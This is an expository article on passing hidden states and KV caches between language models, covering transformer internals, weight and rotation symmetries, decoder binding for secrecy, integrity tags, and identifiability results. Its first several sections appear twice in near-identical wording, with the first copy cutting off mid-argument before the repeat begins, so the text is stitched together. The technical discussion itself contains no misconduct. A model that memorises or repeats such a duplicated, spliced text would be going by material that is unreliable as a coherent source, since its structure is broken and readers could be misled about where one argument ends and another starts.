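# Passing latent representations between separately trained AI models: compatibility, translation and binding a decoder to one model

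## What models send when they exchange internal states

Latent communication is the exchange of internal vectors between AI models in place of text. Developers usually connect language models through text. For example, one model writes a plan, a second critiques it, and a third revises it. In a latent channel, the sender instead passes on some of the numbers it computed internally. These numbers are its *states*, also called latent or hidden representations, and the states it sends form a *latent message*. The field is young, and nearly all of the eighteen works compared in *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) date from 2025 and 2026.

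### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A small example is Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters that appears in many experiments on latent communication. Suppose its input is "The ferry leaves at nine".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the vocabulary size as 151,669. The model looks up each number in a table that holds one vector, called an *embedding*, for each vocabulary entry. Each embedding has 2,560 numbers, according to the model's settings file on Hugging Face, a public repository of models. The lookup ignores neighbouring words, so "leaves" has the same embedding here as in a sentence about trees.

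Context comes in through the layers, of which Qwen3-4B has 36. Each layer takes one vector per token and puts out one vector per token of the same width, the *hidden state* at that layer. Most of the mixing between tokens happens in a step called attention. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. (These keys have nothing to do with cryptographic keys, which come up below.) It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and uses the results as weights in an average of the values. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, writes the step as

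$$o_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V,$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values, $d_h$ is the length of one key, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. A layer runs several such comparisons side by side, called heads, then adds the result to the token's vector. A further small network adds its own contribution. By the later layers, the state at "leaves" can reflect the fact that a ferry is departing.

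After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state $h_t$ by an output matrix and applies softmax, which gives a probability for each vocabulary entry. A sampling rule picks one token, the model appends it to the input, and the process repeats.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and earlier ones, so they stay the same as the text grows. The model stores them in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them. It fills the cache for the whole prompt in parallel (the *prefill* phase), then adds one entry per layer for each new token it writes (the *decode* phase). The count of numbers stored per token is twice the number of layers, times the number of key-value heads, times the length of one key. For Qwen3-4B that is 2 × 36 × 8 × 128, or 73,728 numbers, about 29 times the size of one hidden state. Cache size depends on the model's design as well as its size. In Singh's comparison,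 the older Llama-2-13B needs 0.82 MB of cache per token and the larger Llama-3-70B only 0.33 MB, because groups of query heads in the newer model share keys and values.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, give evidence that cache entries also hold information from earlier tokens, so the cache is not simply a list of facts, one per token. They put a record in the prompt, updated it later, and then hid the old record's cache entries from Qwen3-4B. The model still answered 74% of questions about the earlier situation, but only 33% when they also recomputed the later entries with the old record hidden. The original later entries contained information from the record because they were computed while it was visible. Sending part of a cache therefore also sends traces of text the sender had already processed.

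### Weights, training and seeds

The tables and matrices above consist of *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. Training starts from random weights, runs examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A pseudorandom number generator supplies the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. The *seed* is the number that initialises this generator.

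In a small experiment reported in *Keys in the Weights*, Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) trained three transformers with the same design on the same 6,000 strings of random characters, changing only the random seed. Each had an *encoder*, which turned a string into one 256-number state per character, and a *decoder*, trained to rebuild the string from those states. All three learned the task about equally well, rebuilding between 86% and 92% of unseen strings exactly, but the different seeds left their weights far apart. A second run with the first seed reproduced the first model bit for bit, though this depends on hardware and software, so builders should not count on it.

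A language model such as Qwen3-4B has no built-in division between encoder and decoder, but one can split it at any layer. The layers below the split then act as the encoder of the state at that point, and the layers above act as its decoder. Confusingly, the literature calls the whole network "decoder-only".

### What is sent, how it is aligned, how it is fused

Liu classifies latent channels by what the sender exposes, which parts of the sender and receiver correspond, and how the receiver incorporates the message into its own computation. The main options for what the sender exposes are below, with ordinary text for comparison.

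| Message | What it contains | Size per token in Qwen3-4B | Where it enters the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The identity of one vocabulary entry | About 17 bits | The embedding table |
| Embedding | The vector for one token, or a weighted mix of several | 2,560 numbers | The input layer |
| Hidden state | One token in its context, at one layer | 2,560 numbers | The input layer, or a chosen layer further up |
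| KV cache | Keys and values for one token at every layer | 73,728 numbers | The attention step of each layer |

Sending a single token's embedding conveys no more than sending the token as text, since the receiver could look the embedding up. A mixture of embeddings can convey more. In CIPHER, an early method that Liu describes, the sender averages the embeddings of all the tokens it might have written next, weighted by their probabilities, so the message keeps the alternatives that sampling would discard. Hidden states carry more information still, because they include the effects of context. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) collect the sender's last-layer state for each token of its message, rescale the states with a small trained adapter, and place the resulting sequence among the receiver's input embeddings.

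A KV cache contains the most information and requires sending the most data. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) reports about 279 MB of cache per question with Qwen3-4B. At two bytes per number, that corresponds to roughly 1,900 tokens, whose text would fit in a few kilobytes. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also objects that a cache consists of the sender's working memory, while the receiver needs the message. Its method sends only the last 64 final-layer states of the message, which take up about a third of a megabyte at two bytes per number.

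Even two copies of the same model can need alignment. Liu calls their internal spaces identical by construction, which is right as long as each state goes back in at the layer it came from. But many methods feed states from the sender's last layer into the receiver's first, and the spaces of those two layers do not match even within a single model. Peng and colleagues found that final-layer states in Qwen3-4B were on average about 140 times as long as input embeddings. Without correction, such vectors would dominate the receiver's attention.

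*KVMARK* (2026) points out that a shared architecture makes one agent's KV cache dimensionally compatible with another's attention layers. The receiver can therefore load the cache, but whether it can interpret the values correctly depends on the weights. Separately trained models generally arrange their internal coordinates differently, even when every dimension matches.

The simplest fusion method is to put the message before the receiver's own input, as if it were the start of the prompt. A KV cache goes before the receiver's cache in the same way, at each layer. Other methods add the sender's state to one of the receiver's, overwrite part of the receiver's cache, or train an extra attention step over the sender's states. The choice of method affects what can go wrong. For example, keys computed for one position in the sender's text may end up at a different position in the receiver's.

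### Why skip the text, and what text is good for

One reason to send latent messages instead of text is to save time. To send text, the sender has to generate it token by token, with a full pass through the network for each token, and the receiver then has to process it from the embedding layer up. A latent message can avoid some or all of this computation.

The other motive is to send more information. Sampling one token from a vocabulary of this size conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers can hold about 41,000. Du and colleagues describe text as a lossy downsampling of the sender's states into a single line of words, which omits the reasoning paths the sender explored and dropped.

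I would not put much weight on the ratio of those two numbers, some 2,400 to one.

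## What models send when they exchange internal states

Latent communication is the exchange of internal vectors between AI models in place of text. Developers who combine several language models usually have them exchange text. For example, one model writes a plan, a second writes a critique, and a third revises the plan. In a latent channel, the sender instead passes on some of the numbers it computed internally. These numbers are its *states*, also called latent or hidden representations, and the states it passes on form a *latent message*. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares eighteen works in this young field, nearly all from 2025 and 2026.

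### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. One small example is Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters that appears in many experiments on latent communication. Suppose its input is "The ferry leaves at nine".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), that vocabulary has 151,669 entries. The model looks up each number in a table with one vector per entry. This vector is the token's *embedding*, and the settings file on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, gives its length as 2,560 numbers. "Leaves" has the same embedding here as in a sentence about trees, because the lookup doesn't depend on neighbouring words.

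Context comes in through the layers, of which Qwen3-4B has 36. Each layer takes one vector per token and puts out one vector per token of the same width, the *hidden state* at that layer. The mixing between tokens happens in a step called attention. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. (These keys have nothing to do with cryptographic keys, which come up below.) It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and uses the results as weights in an average of the values. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, writes the step as

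$$o_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V,$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values, $d_h$ is the length of one key, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. A layer runs several such comparisons side by side, called heads, then adds the result to the token's vector. A further small network adds its own contribution. By the later layers, the state at "leaves" can reflect the fact that a ferry is departing.

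After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by an output matrix and applies softmax, which gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, the model appends it to the input, and the process repeats.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and earlier ones, so they stay the same as the text grows, and the model stores them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them. It fills the cache for the whole prompt in parallel (the *prefill* phase), then adds one entry per layer for each new token (the *decode* phase). The count of numbers stored per token is twice the number of layers, times the number of key-value heads, times the length of one key. For Qwen3-4B that is 2 × 36 × 8 × 128, or 73,728 numbers, about 29 times the size of one hidden state. Cache size depends on a model's design as much as on its parameter count. In Singh's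 comparison, the older Llama-2-13B needs 0.82 MB of cache per token and the much larger Llama-3-70B only 0.33 MB, because groups of query heads in the newer model share keys and values.

A cache entry can hold information from earlier tokens as well as its own. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, put a record in the prompt, updated it later, and then hid the old record's cache entries from the model. Qwen3-4B still answered 74% of questions about the earlier situation correctly, but only 33% when they also recomputed the later entries with the old record hidden. The later entries had absorbed information from the record while it was visible. Sending part of a cache may therefore also send traces of whatever the sending model had read before.

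### Weights, training and seeds

The tables and matrices above consist of *weights*, numbers whose values are set during training. Training starts with random weights, runs examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. A pseudorandom number generator supplies the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. The number that initialises this generator is the *seed*.

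In a small experiment reported in *Keys in the Weights*, Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) trained three transformers with the same design on the same 6,000 strings of random characters, changing only the random seed. Each had an *encoder*, which turned a string into one 256-number state per character, and a *decoder*, which had to rebuild the string from those states. All three did about equally well, rebuilding between 86% and 92% of unseen strings exactly, but their weights ended up far apart. A second run with the first seed reproduced the first model bit for bit, though builders should not count on this because it depends on hardware and software.

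One can split a language model such as Qwen3-4B at any layer, although it has no built-in boundary between encoder and decoder. The layers below the split then act as the encoder of the state at that point, and the layers above act as its decoder. Confusingly, the literature calls the whole network "decoder-only".

### What to send, how to align it, how to fuse it

Liu classifies latent channels by what the sender exposes, which parts of the sender and receiver correspond, and how the receiver incorporates the message into its own computation. These are the main options for what the sender exposes, with ordinary text included for comparison.

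| Message | What it contains | Size per token in Qwen3-4B | Where it enters the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The identity of one vocabulary entry | About 17 bits | The embedding table |
| Embedding | The vector for one token, or a weighted mix of several | 2,560 numbers | The input layer |
| Hidden state | One token in its context, at one layer | 2,560 numbers | The input layer, or a chosen layer further up |
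| KV cache | Keys and values for one token at every layer | 73,728 numbers | The attention step of each layer |

A single token's embedding conveys no more than the token itself, since a receiver with the same embedding table could look it up. A mixture of embeddings can carry more. In CIPHER, an early method that Liu describes, the sender averages the embeddings of all the tokens it might have written next, weighted by their probabilities, so the message keeps the alternatives that sampling would discard. Hidden states also include the effects of context. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) collect the sender's last-layer state for each token of its message, rescale the sequence with a small trained adapter, and place it among the receiver's input embeddings.

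A KV cache contains the most information and requires sending the most data. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) reports about 279 MB of cache per question with Qwen3-4B. At two bytes per number, that is the cache for roughly 1,900 tokens, whose text would fit in about ten kilobytes. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also objects that a cache consists of the sender's working memory, while the receiver needs the message. Its method sends only the last 64 final-layer states of the message, which take up about a third of a megabyte at two bytes per number.

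Even two copies of one model can need their states aligned. Liu calls their internal spaces identical by construction, which is true as long as each state goes back in at the layer it came from. But several methods feed the sender's last-layer states into the receiver's first layer, and the spaces at those two layers differ even within a single model. Peng and colleagues found that final-layer states in Qwen3-4B had, on average, about 140 times the norm of input embeddings. Without correction, such vectors would dominate the receiver's attention.

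*KVMARK* (2026) points out that when two agents share an architecture, one agent's KV cache has the right dimensions for the other's attention layers. The receiver can therefore load the cache, but whether it can use the values depends on the weights. Separately trained models generally arrange their internal coordinates differently, even when all their dimensions match.

The simplest fusion method is to put the message before the receiver's input, as if it were the start of the prompt. A KV cache similarly goes before the receiver's cache at every layer. Other methods add the sender's state to one of the receiver's, overwrite part of the receiver's cache, or train an extra attention step over the sender's states. These methods can fail in different ways. For example, keys that the sender computed for one position in its text may land at a different position in the receiver's.

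### Why skip the text, and what text is good for

One reason to send internal states instead of text is to save time. To send text, the sender has to generate it token by token, with a full pass through the network for each token, and the receiver then has to process it from the embedding layer up. A latent message can avoid some or all of this work.

The other motive is to send more information. One token from a vocabulary of this size conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers can hold about 41,000. Du and colleagues describe text as a downsampling of the sender's states that keeps a single line of words and leaves out the alternative reasoning paths.

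The ratio between those two figures deserves little weight because it measures storage, and a receiver may be unable to use most of the digits in a state. Text also loses only what the receiver cannot recompute. If both models have the same weights and have processed the same context, the receiver can run the sender's tokens through its own layers and reproduce the sender's states. Latent messages therefore probably carry extra information mainly when the sender has processed material that the receiver has not, or has reasoned in latent states without writing tokens.

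Measured gains are far smaller than the capacity figures. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) derive a theoretical advantage over text of up to 236 times for Qwen3-4B. In their tests, agents that passed KV caches finished about four times faster than agents that wrote to each other, with 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and accuracy up to 14.6% higher. These gains do not carry over to every model. When Peng and colleagues ran the same method on OLMo3-7B-Think, it averaged 55.1% across five benchmarks, compared with 73.9% for text.

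Whether a latent channel saves time in a given system is a matter of arithmetic. Liu gives the condition

$$t_{\text{saved}} > t_{\text{setup}} + \frac{S}{B} + t_{\text{align}} + t_{\text{inject}},$$

where $S$ is the size of the message, $B$ the bandwidth, and the other terms on the right are the times for setting up the transfer, aligning the states and inserting them. Brito and Baquero's 279 MB would take about a fifth of a second over a ten-gigabit link, and 22 seconds over a 100-megabit one. On the slower link, sending text and recomputing will often win.

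Another advantage of text, which no such formula captures, is that any person or language model can read it, including models that did not exist when it was written. Latent channels often lack this advantage, even among models of one family. *See What I See, Know What I Think*, a 2026 paper on sharing caches between different models, trains an adapter for each pair and lists the need to train another for every new pair as a limitation. If each direction needs its own adapter, ten models that all talk to each other need ninety.

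### Two opposite aims

Most people who work on latent messages want other models to be able to read them, so they see incompatible internal coordinates as an obstacle and adapters as the solution.

A smaller group wants to prevent outside models from reading a sender's states. Okatan and colleagues propose that the sender publish its states, architecture and training recipe, and keep only the weights private. The paired decoder should then recover the message while every other decoder produces gibberish. This property, called *decoder binding*, relies on incompatibility between models, so an adapter that lets an outsider's decoder read the states counts as an attack.

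Much of the same evidence therefore applies to both aims. If one model fails to read another's raw states, the channel needs a translation. That failure is weaker evidence that the states are secret, because an outsider might fit a translation too. In *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, Marincat (2026) found that independently trained groups of model copies mostly could not use each other's learned messages, even after several kinds of fitted alignment, but still declined to call the codes private ciphers.

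### Secrecy, integrity and proof of origin

Claims about decoder binding tend to mix up three properties that security engineers treat separately. *Secrecy* means someone without the key learns nothing useful about the content. *Integrity* means the receiver can tell if anyone altered the message on the way. *Proof of origin* means the receiver can establish who made the message. A signed public notice has integrity and proof of origin but no secrecy. A letter encrypted with the recipient's published key is secret, but anyone could have written it.

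Okatan and colleagues present decoder binding as both access control and authentication, and they include resistance to forged states in their security goal. Their main experiment tests only whether decoders from other seeds can rebuild the text. It therefore tests secrecy only, and only against an outsider who tries a mismatched decoder and nothing else.

Readable output is weak evidence that a message arrived unaltered. A decoder turns any array of the right shape into some output, so an altered state produces different text without any warning. Errors in the text are a poor sign of tampering, since even the best of the three models got about one string in twelve wrong with nobody interfering. Readable output also doesn't prove who sent the message or when. An attacker who recorded an old message can send it again, and it will decode as well as it did the first time. Okatan and colleagues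 advise users to attach a signature or a message authentication code. The latter is an *integrity tag*, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, and that the receiver checks.

Brito and Baquero describe such a tag for KV caches. It ties the cache to the sender's identity, the session and the model, so a cache from another session or agent fails the check. The tag does not hide the cache's contents, so anyone who intercepts the cache can still try to read it. It also doesn't check whether the content is sound, so a misleading state from a genuine sender will pass if it is tagged correctly.

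## Why separately trained models use different internal coordinates

The three transformers that Okatan and colleagues trained from different seeds did their task about equally well with very different weights. This is possible because the training loss depends only on a network's output. The state in the middle affects the loss only through what the decoder makes of it, so any change to the encoder that the decoder undoes leaves the loss exactly as it was. Write $E$ for the encoder, $D$ for the decoder and $Q$ for any invertible change to the state. Then

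$$D(E(x)) = (D\circ Q^{-1})\big((Q\circ E)(x)\big).$$

For any invertible map $Q$, a model with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ gives the same output for every input as a model with encoder $Q\circ E$ and decoder $D\circ Q^{-1}$. If networks of one design can represent both models, they have the same loss, so training has no basis in the loss for favoring either.

### Two perfect models that cannot read each other

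Suppose a message consists of two numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$. Model A stores the message unchanged as its state, and its decoder reads off the two numbers. Model B stores the same message as $(-x_2, x_1)$, rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. Its decoder takes a state $(h_1, h_2)$ and reverses the rotation, with $x_1 = h_2$ and $x_2 = -h_1$.

For the message (3, 1), A's state is (3, 1) and B's is (−1, 3), and each decoder recovers (3, 1) from its own model's state. But B's decoder returns (1, −3) when it reads A's state, and A's decoder returns (−1, 3) when it reads B's. Both wrong answers are well-formed pairs of numbers, with no sign of an error. Each decoder reads the other model's state correctly only when the message is (0, 0).

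The matrix

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

turns A's states into B's. Applied to (3, 1), it gives (−1, 3), which B decodes correctly. An adapter between these two models therefore needs only four numbers, and a few paired examples are enough to find them.

### The symmetries of real networks

A *symmetry* of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its outputs the same. In a network made only of linear layers, a hidden layer's output can be multiplied by any invertible matrix $Q$, because the next layer can undo the change by multiplying by $Q^{-1}$. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) analyses this case. Real networks have nonlinear functions between their layers, which restrict the choice of $Q$.

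One symmetry that survives is reordering. A typical layer computes $z_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. Because $\sigma$ treats every unit alike, it makes no difference whether one shuffles the units before or after applying it. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the resulting symmetry, for any permutation matrix $P$, as

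$$W_\ell' = PW_\ell,\qquad b_\ell' = Pb_\ell,\qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1}P^\top.$$

The first two changes reorder the units, and the third adjusts the next layer to match the new order. A small network with three layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ such reorderings. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has about $10^{55109}$.

Rescaling is another symmetry, and it depends on the nonlinear function. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights coming into a ReLU unit, along with its bias, doubles its output, and halving the outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor works. Smoother functions lack this property, but many recent language models use gated layers that multiply two branches together, and one of those branches can be rescaled freely because it has no nonlinear function.

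Neither of these changes affects the hidden states that a transformer passes from layer to layer. These states form the *residual stream*, a running total to which each layer adds its contribution. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that one can rotate the stream by any orthogonal matrix $Q$ without changing the model's output, provided the weights are adjusted to match. With states written as rows, one multiplies the embedding table and every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, and every matrix that reads from it, including the output matrix, by $Q^\top$. The same $Q$ has to apply from the embeddings to the output because all layers add to the same total.

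Why only orthogonal matrices? Between the layers' operations, a transformer normalises its vectors. The usual method in current models, RMSNorm, divides each vector by a measure of its length. A rotation leaves length alone, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(XQ)\,Q^\top = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(X).$$

A general invertible matrix stretches some vectors more than others, so normalising after applying it gives a different result from normalising before. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) therefore restricts its proofs from general invertible matrices to orthogonal ones once the model has normalisation layers.

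RMSNorm usually has a learned scale for each coordinate, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different scales. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with four-bit numbers, therefore absorbs the scales into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer preserves the network's outputs. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too, so that the network computes the same outputs using RMSNorm and can be rotated.

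The symmetry also holds numerically. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a trained model with 200 million parameters. The rotations changed its loss, about 3.02, by far less than the loss varied between training runs with different seeds.

A KV cache has its own coordinates, separate from those of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the keys and values, because the matrices that compute them undo the rotation first. But attention uses queries and keys only through their dot products, which stay the same when both are rotated by the same matrix. The values can also be rotated if the attention step's output matrix undoes the rotation. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses rotations inside attention to align models before merging them. *Privacy from Symmetry*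 (2026) proves that a transformer block tolerates a rotated stream, rotated queries and keys, and reordered feed-forward units all at once.

Qwen3-4B encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its queries and keys, which limits the choice of coordinates for keys but not for values. With 36 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, its cache has 288 separate value spaces, each with its own arbitrary coordinates. Translating between two models' caches requires handling all of these spaces, while translating hidden states at one layer requires handling only one.

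### What the seed decides

Each symmetry turns one solution into a large family of equally good ones, and the random seed determines which one training reaches. Reordering the hidden units in a network's starting weights reorders every gradient in the same way, so training ends at a reordered version of the same solution. Starting weights are usually drawn independently from one distribution per layer, so every order is equally likely.

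Two networks trained from different seeds may be the same network with its units shuffled. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) made a similar conjecture in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, that after a suitable reordering of units, one could move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's without the loss rising. Ainsworth and colleagues found such reorderings for pairs of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, but on the larger ImageNet the loss still rose along the line. They also constructed solutions that no reordering connects, so the conjecture can hold only for the solutions that ordinary training tends to find.

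Later evidence suggests that seeds change more than the order of a network's units. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks even after reordering, and concludes that training at large learning rates finds genuinely diverse solutions. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), existing evidence supports only a pairwise version of the conjecture, in which a network may need a different reordering for each network it is compared with. A single reordering that worked for all of them would be more useful, because many models could then share one set of coordinates. The paper gives some early evidence that this gets easier as networks get wider.

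### Why some coordinates still stand out

In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream are special, though none should be if all rotations of the stream are equally good. Elhage and colleagues build on the finding that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other. In their own model, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates.

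Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, can show whether a model's features align with individual coordinates. If the features point in random directions, a state's coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, which indicates outliers. After a random rotation it fell to almost exactly 3, so the outliers were tied to individual coordinates.

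Replacing LayerNorm, an obvious suspected cause, with a normalisation that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers. A model trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers' computations performed just as well. Its stream had no outliers, but the coordinates in which the layers computed still had them. This left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the main suspected cause. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, using that weight's past gradients, so it depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

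Two later experiments support this. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model and found that they disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its step sizes in rotated coordinates, which also effectively removed the outliers. *S2D* (2026) concludes from such results that the extreme values are mostly by-products of the optimiser. But *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they are useful because they rescale other values, and shows that a model with another way to rescale values has much smaller activations even under Adam. Both accounts may be partly right. The need for rescaling could explain why activations become so large in some directions, and Adam could explain why those directions line up with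 single coordinates.

Two models can have preferred coordinates and still be incompatible. Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so in a network with RMSNorm, swapping coordinates of the residual stream or flipping their signs remains a symmetry of training. Two seeds can both produce outliers, but in different coordinates. Model B's quarter turn consists of one swap and one sign flip, so it could still arise under Adam.

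### Differences that no symmetry removes

The two models discussed so far have the same design and have learned the same thing, but many pairs that a builder would like to connect differ in one or both respects.

Separately trained models may arrange what they learned differently. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, limiting its final states to two numbers so that they could plot them. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two runs had almost identical test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the best linear match between their states gave a mean correlation of only 0.55. Ten classes have very little room in two dimensions, so the example probably exaggerates the problem for wide networks.

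A simpler obstacle is that models can differ in width, the number of values in each internal state. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of one classifier with 512-number states and another with 2,048. A linear map can place the smaller space inside the larger one without loss, but a linear map in the other direction has to discard something.

Depth matters because layer 20 of a 36-layer model has no obvious counterpart in a 28-layer one. The scale of the states also changes with depth. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes measurements in which the residual stream's vectors grew exponentially in length from layer to layer. A state can therefore have the wrong length for the layer where it enters the receiver, like the final-layer states that Peng and colleagues measured. The next normalisation step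 corrects the length for that layer's own computation, but the state stays in the residual stream at its original size, where a state that is too long outweighs whatever the later layers add.

Tokenisers can also split the same text differently. If the sender's tokeniser cuts "ferry" into two pieces and the receiver's keeps it whole, the two models have different numbers of states for the same sentence. Anyone mapping between them first has to decide which states correspond.

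### When two models must agree up to a linear map

Symmetry explains how two equally good models can differ internally. Identifiability theory concerns how much they can differ when their outputs agree. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the final states of two equally good models with matching outputs are related by a single invertible matrix.

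The proof is short. Let $f(x)$ be the model's final state for the context $x$, just before the output matrix, and let $g(y)$ be the output matrix's vector for the token $y$. The model's probability for $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Suppose a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities. Take any two tokens $a$ and $b$ and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

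$$\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)^\top f'(x)=\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^\top f(x).$$

If the states have $M$ numbers, choose $M$ such pairs of tokens and put the differences side by side as the columns of two square matrices, $L'$ and $L$. This gives $L'^\top f'(x)=L^\top f(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, then

$$f'(x)=(LL'^{-1})^\top f(x).$$

The matrix on the right contains only the tokens' output vectors, so the same one works for every context.

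The theorem applies only if the two models have the same set of output tokens, final states of the same width, and identical probabilities for every context. The output vectors must also differ in enough directions for $L$ and $L'$ to be invertible, which is called the *diversity condition*. This requires at least $M+1$ tokens, and Qwen3-4B, whose states have 2,560 numbers, has far more than that. The theorem covers only the final state, and the matrix it guarantees need not be a rotation, since it may stretch some directions and shrink others.

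Roeder and colleagues compared the four published sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear match, last-layer states were much more strongly correlated across model sizes than states at three earlier layers. In small image models, linear similarity increased with the amount of training data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

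Real models never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models to prove that two models' probabilities can be as close as one likes without any linear map connecting their states. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as they made the output vectors longer, but the correlation between the states never rose above about 0.001.

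The derivation above helps to explain this. Its equations use the logarithms of all the probabilities, including the tiny ones. If one model gives an unsuitable token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their losses will be practically the same, but the factor of 1,000 between them has its full effect in the equations.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, which compares log-probabilities across outputs. They prove that if two models are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the dissimilarity of their states is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of values in each state. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so for states of 2,560 values the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0002. Their trained CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the guarantee to apply, even with two-value states. In practice, widening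 the layers from 16 to 256 units on a simple artificial task made the outputs of models trained from different seeds closer and their states more alike.

Linear adapters between final states thus have some theoretical support, at least for models that share a vocabulary and make very similar predictions. No comparable theorem covers channels that send KV caches or states from middle layers. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

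### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim about similarity in 2024, which they called the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal states converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They argued that this happens across different designs and training data, and even between image models and text models.

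An important measure in Huh and colleagues' evidence is the overlap of nearest neighbours between two models. For example, one model might receive 1,024 pictures and the other their captions. For each captioned picture, one lists the ten others whose states are closest in each model, then counts how many appear on both lists. By chance, the overlap would be about 1%. The researchers found that it increased as the language models became more capable.

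In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two flaws in how researchers had measured convergence. First, many similarity scores increase with the width of the models even when their states are unrelated, because wider states allow more accidental correlation. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which tends to be higher for deeper models because there are more pairs to choose from. Since stronger models tend to be both wider and deeper, their scores can rise even if their states are no more alike.

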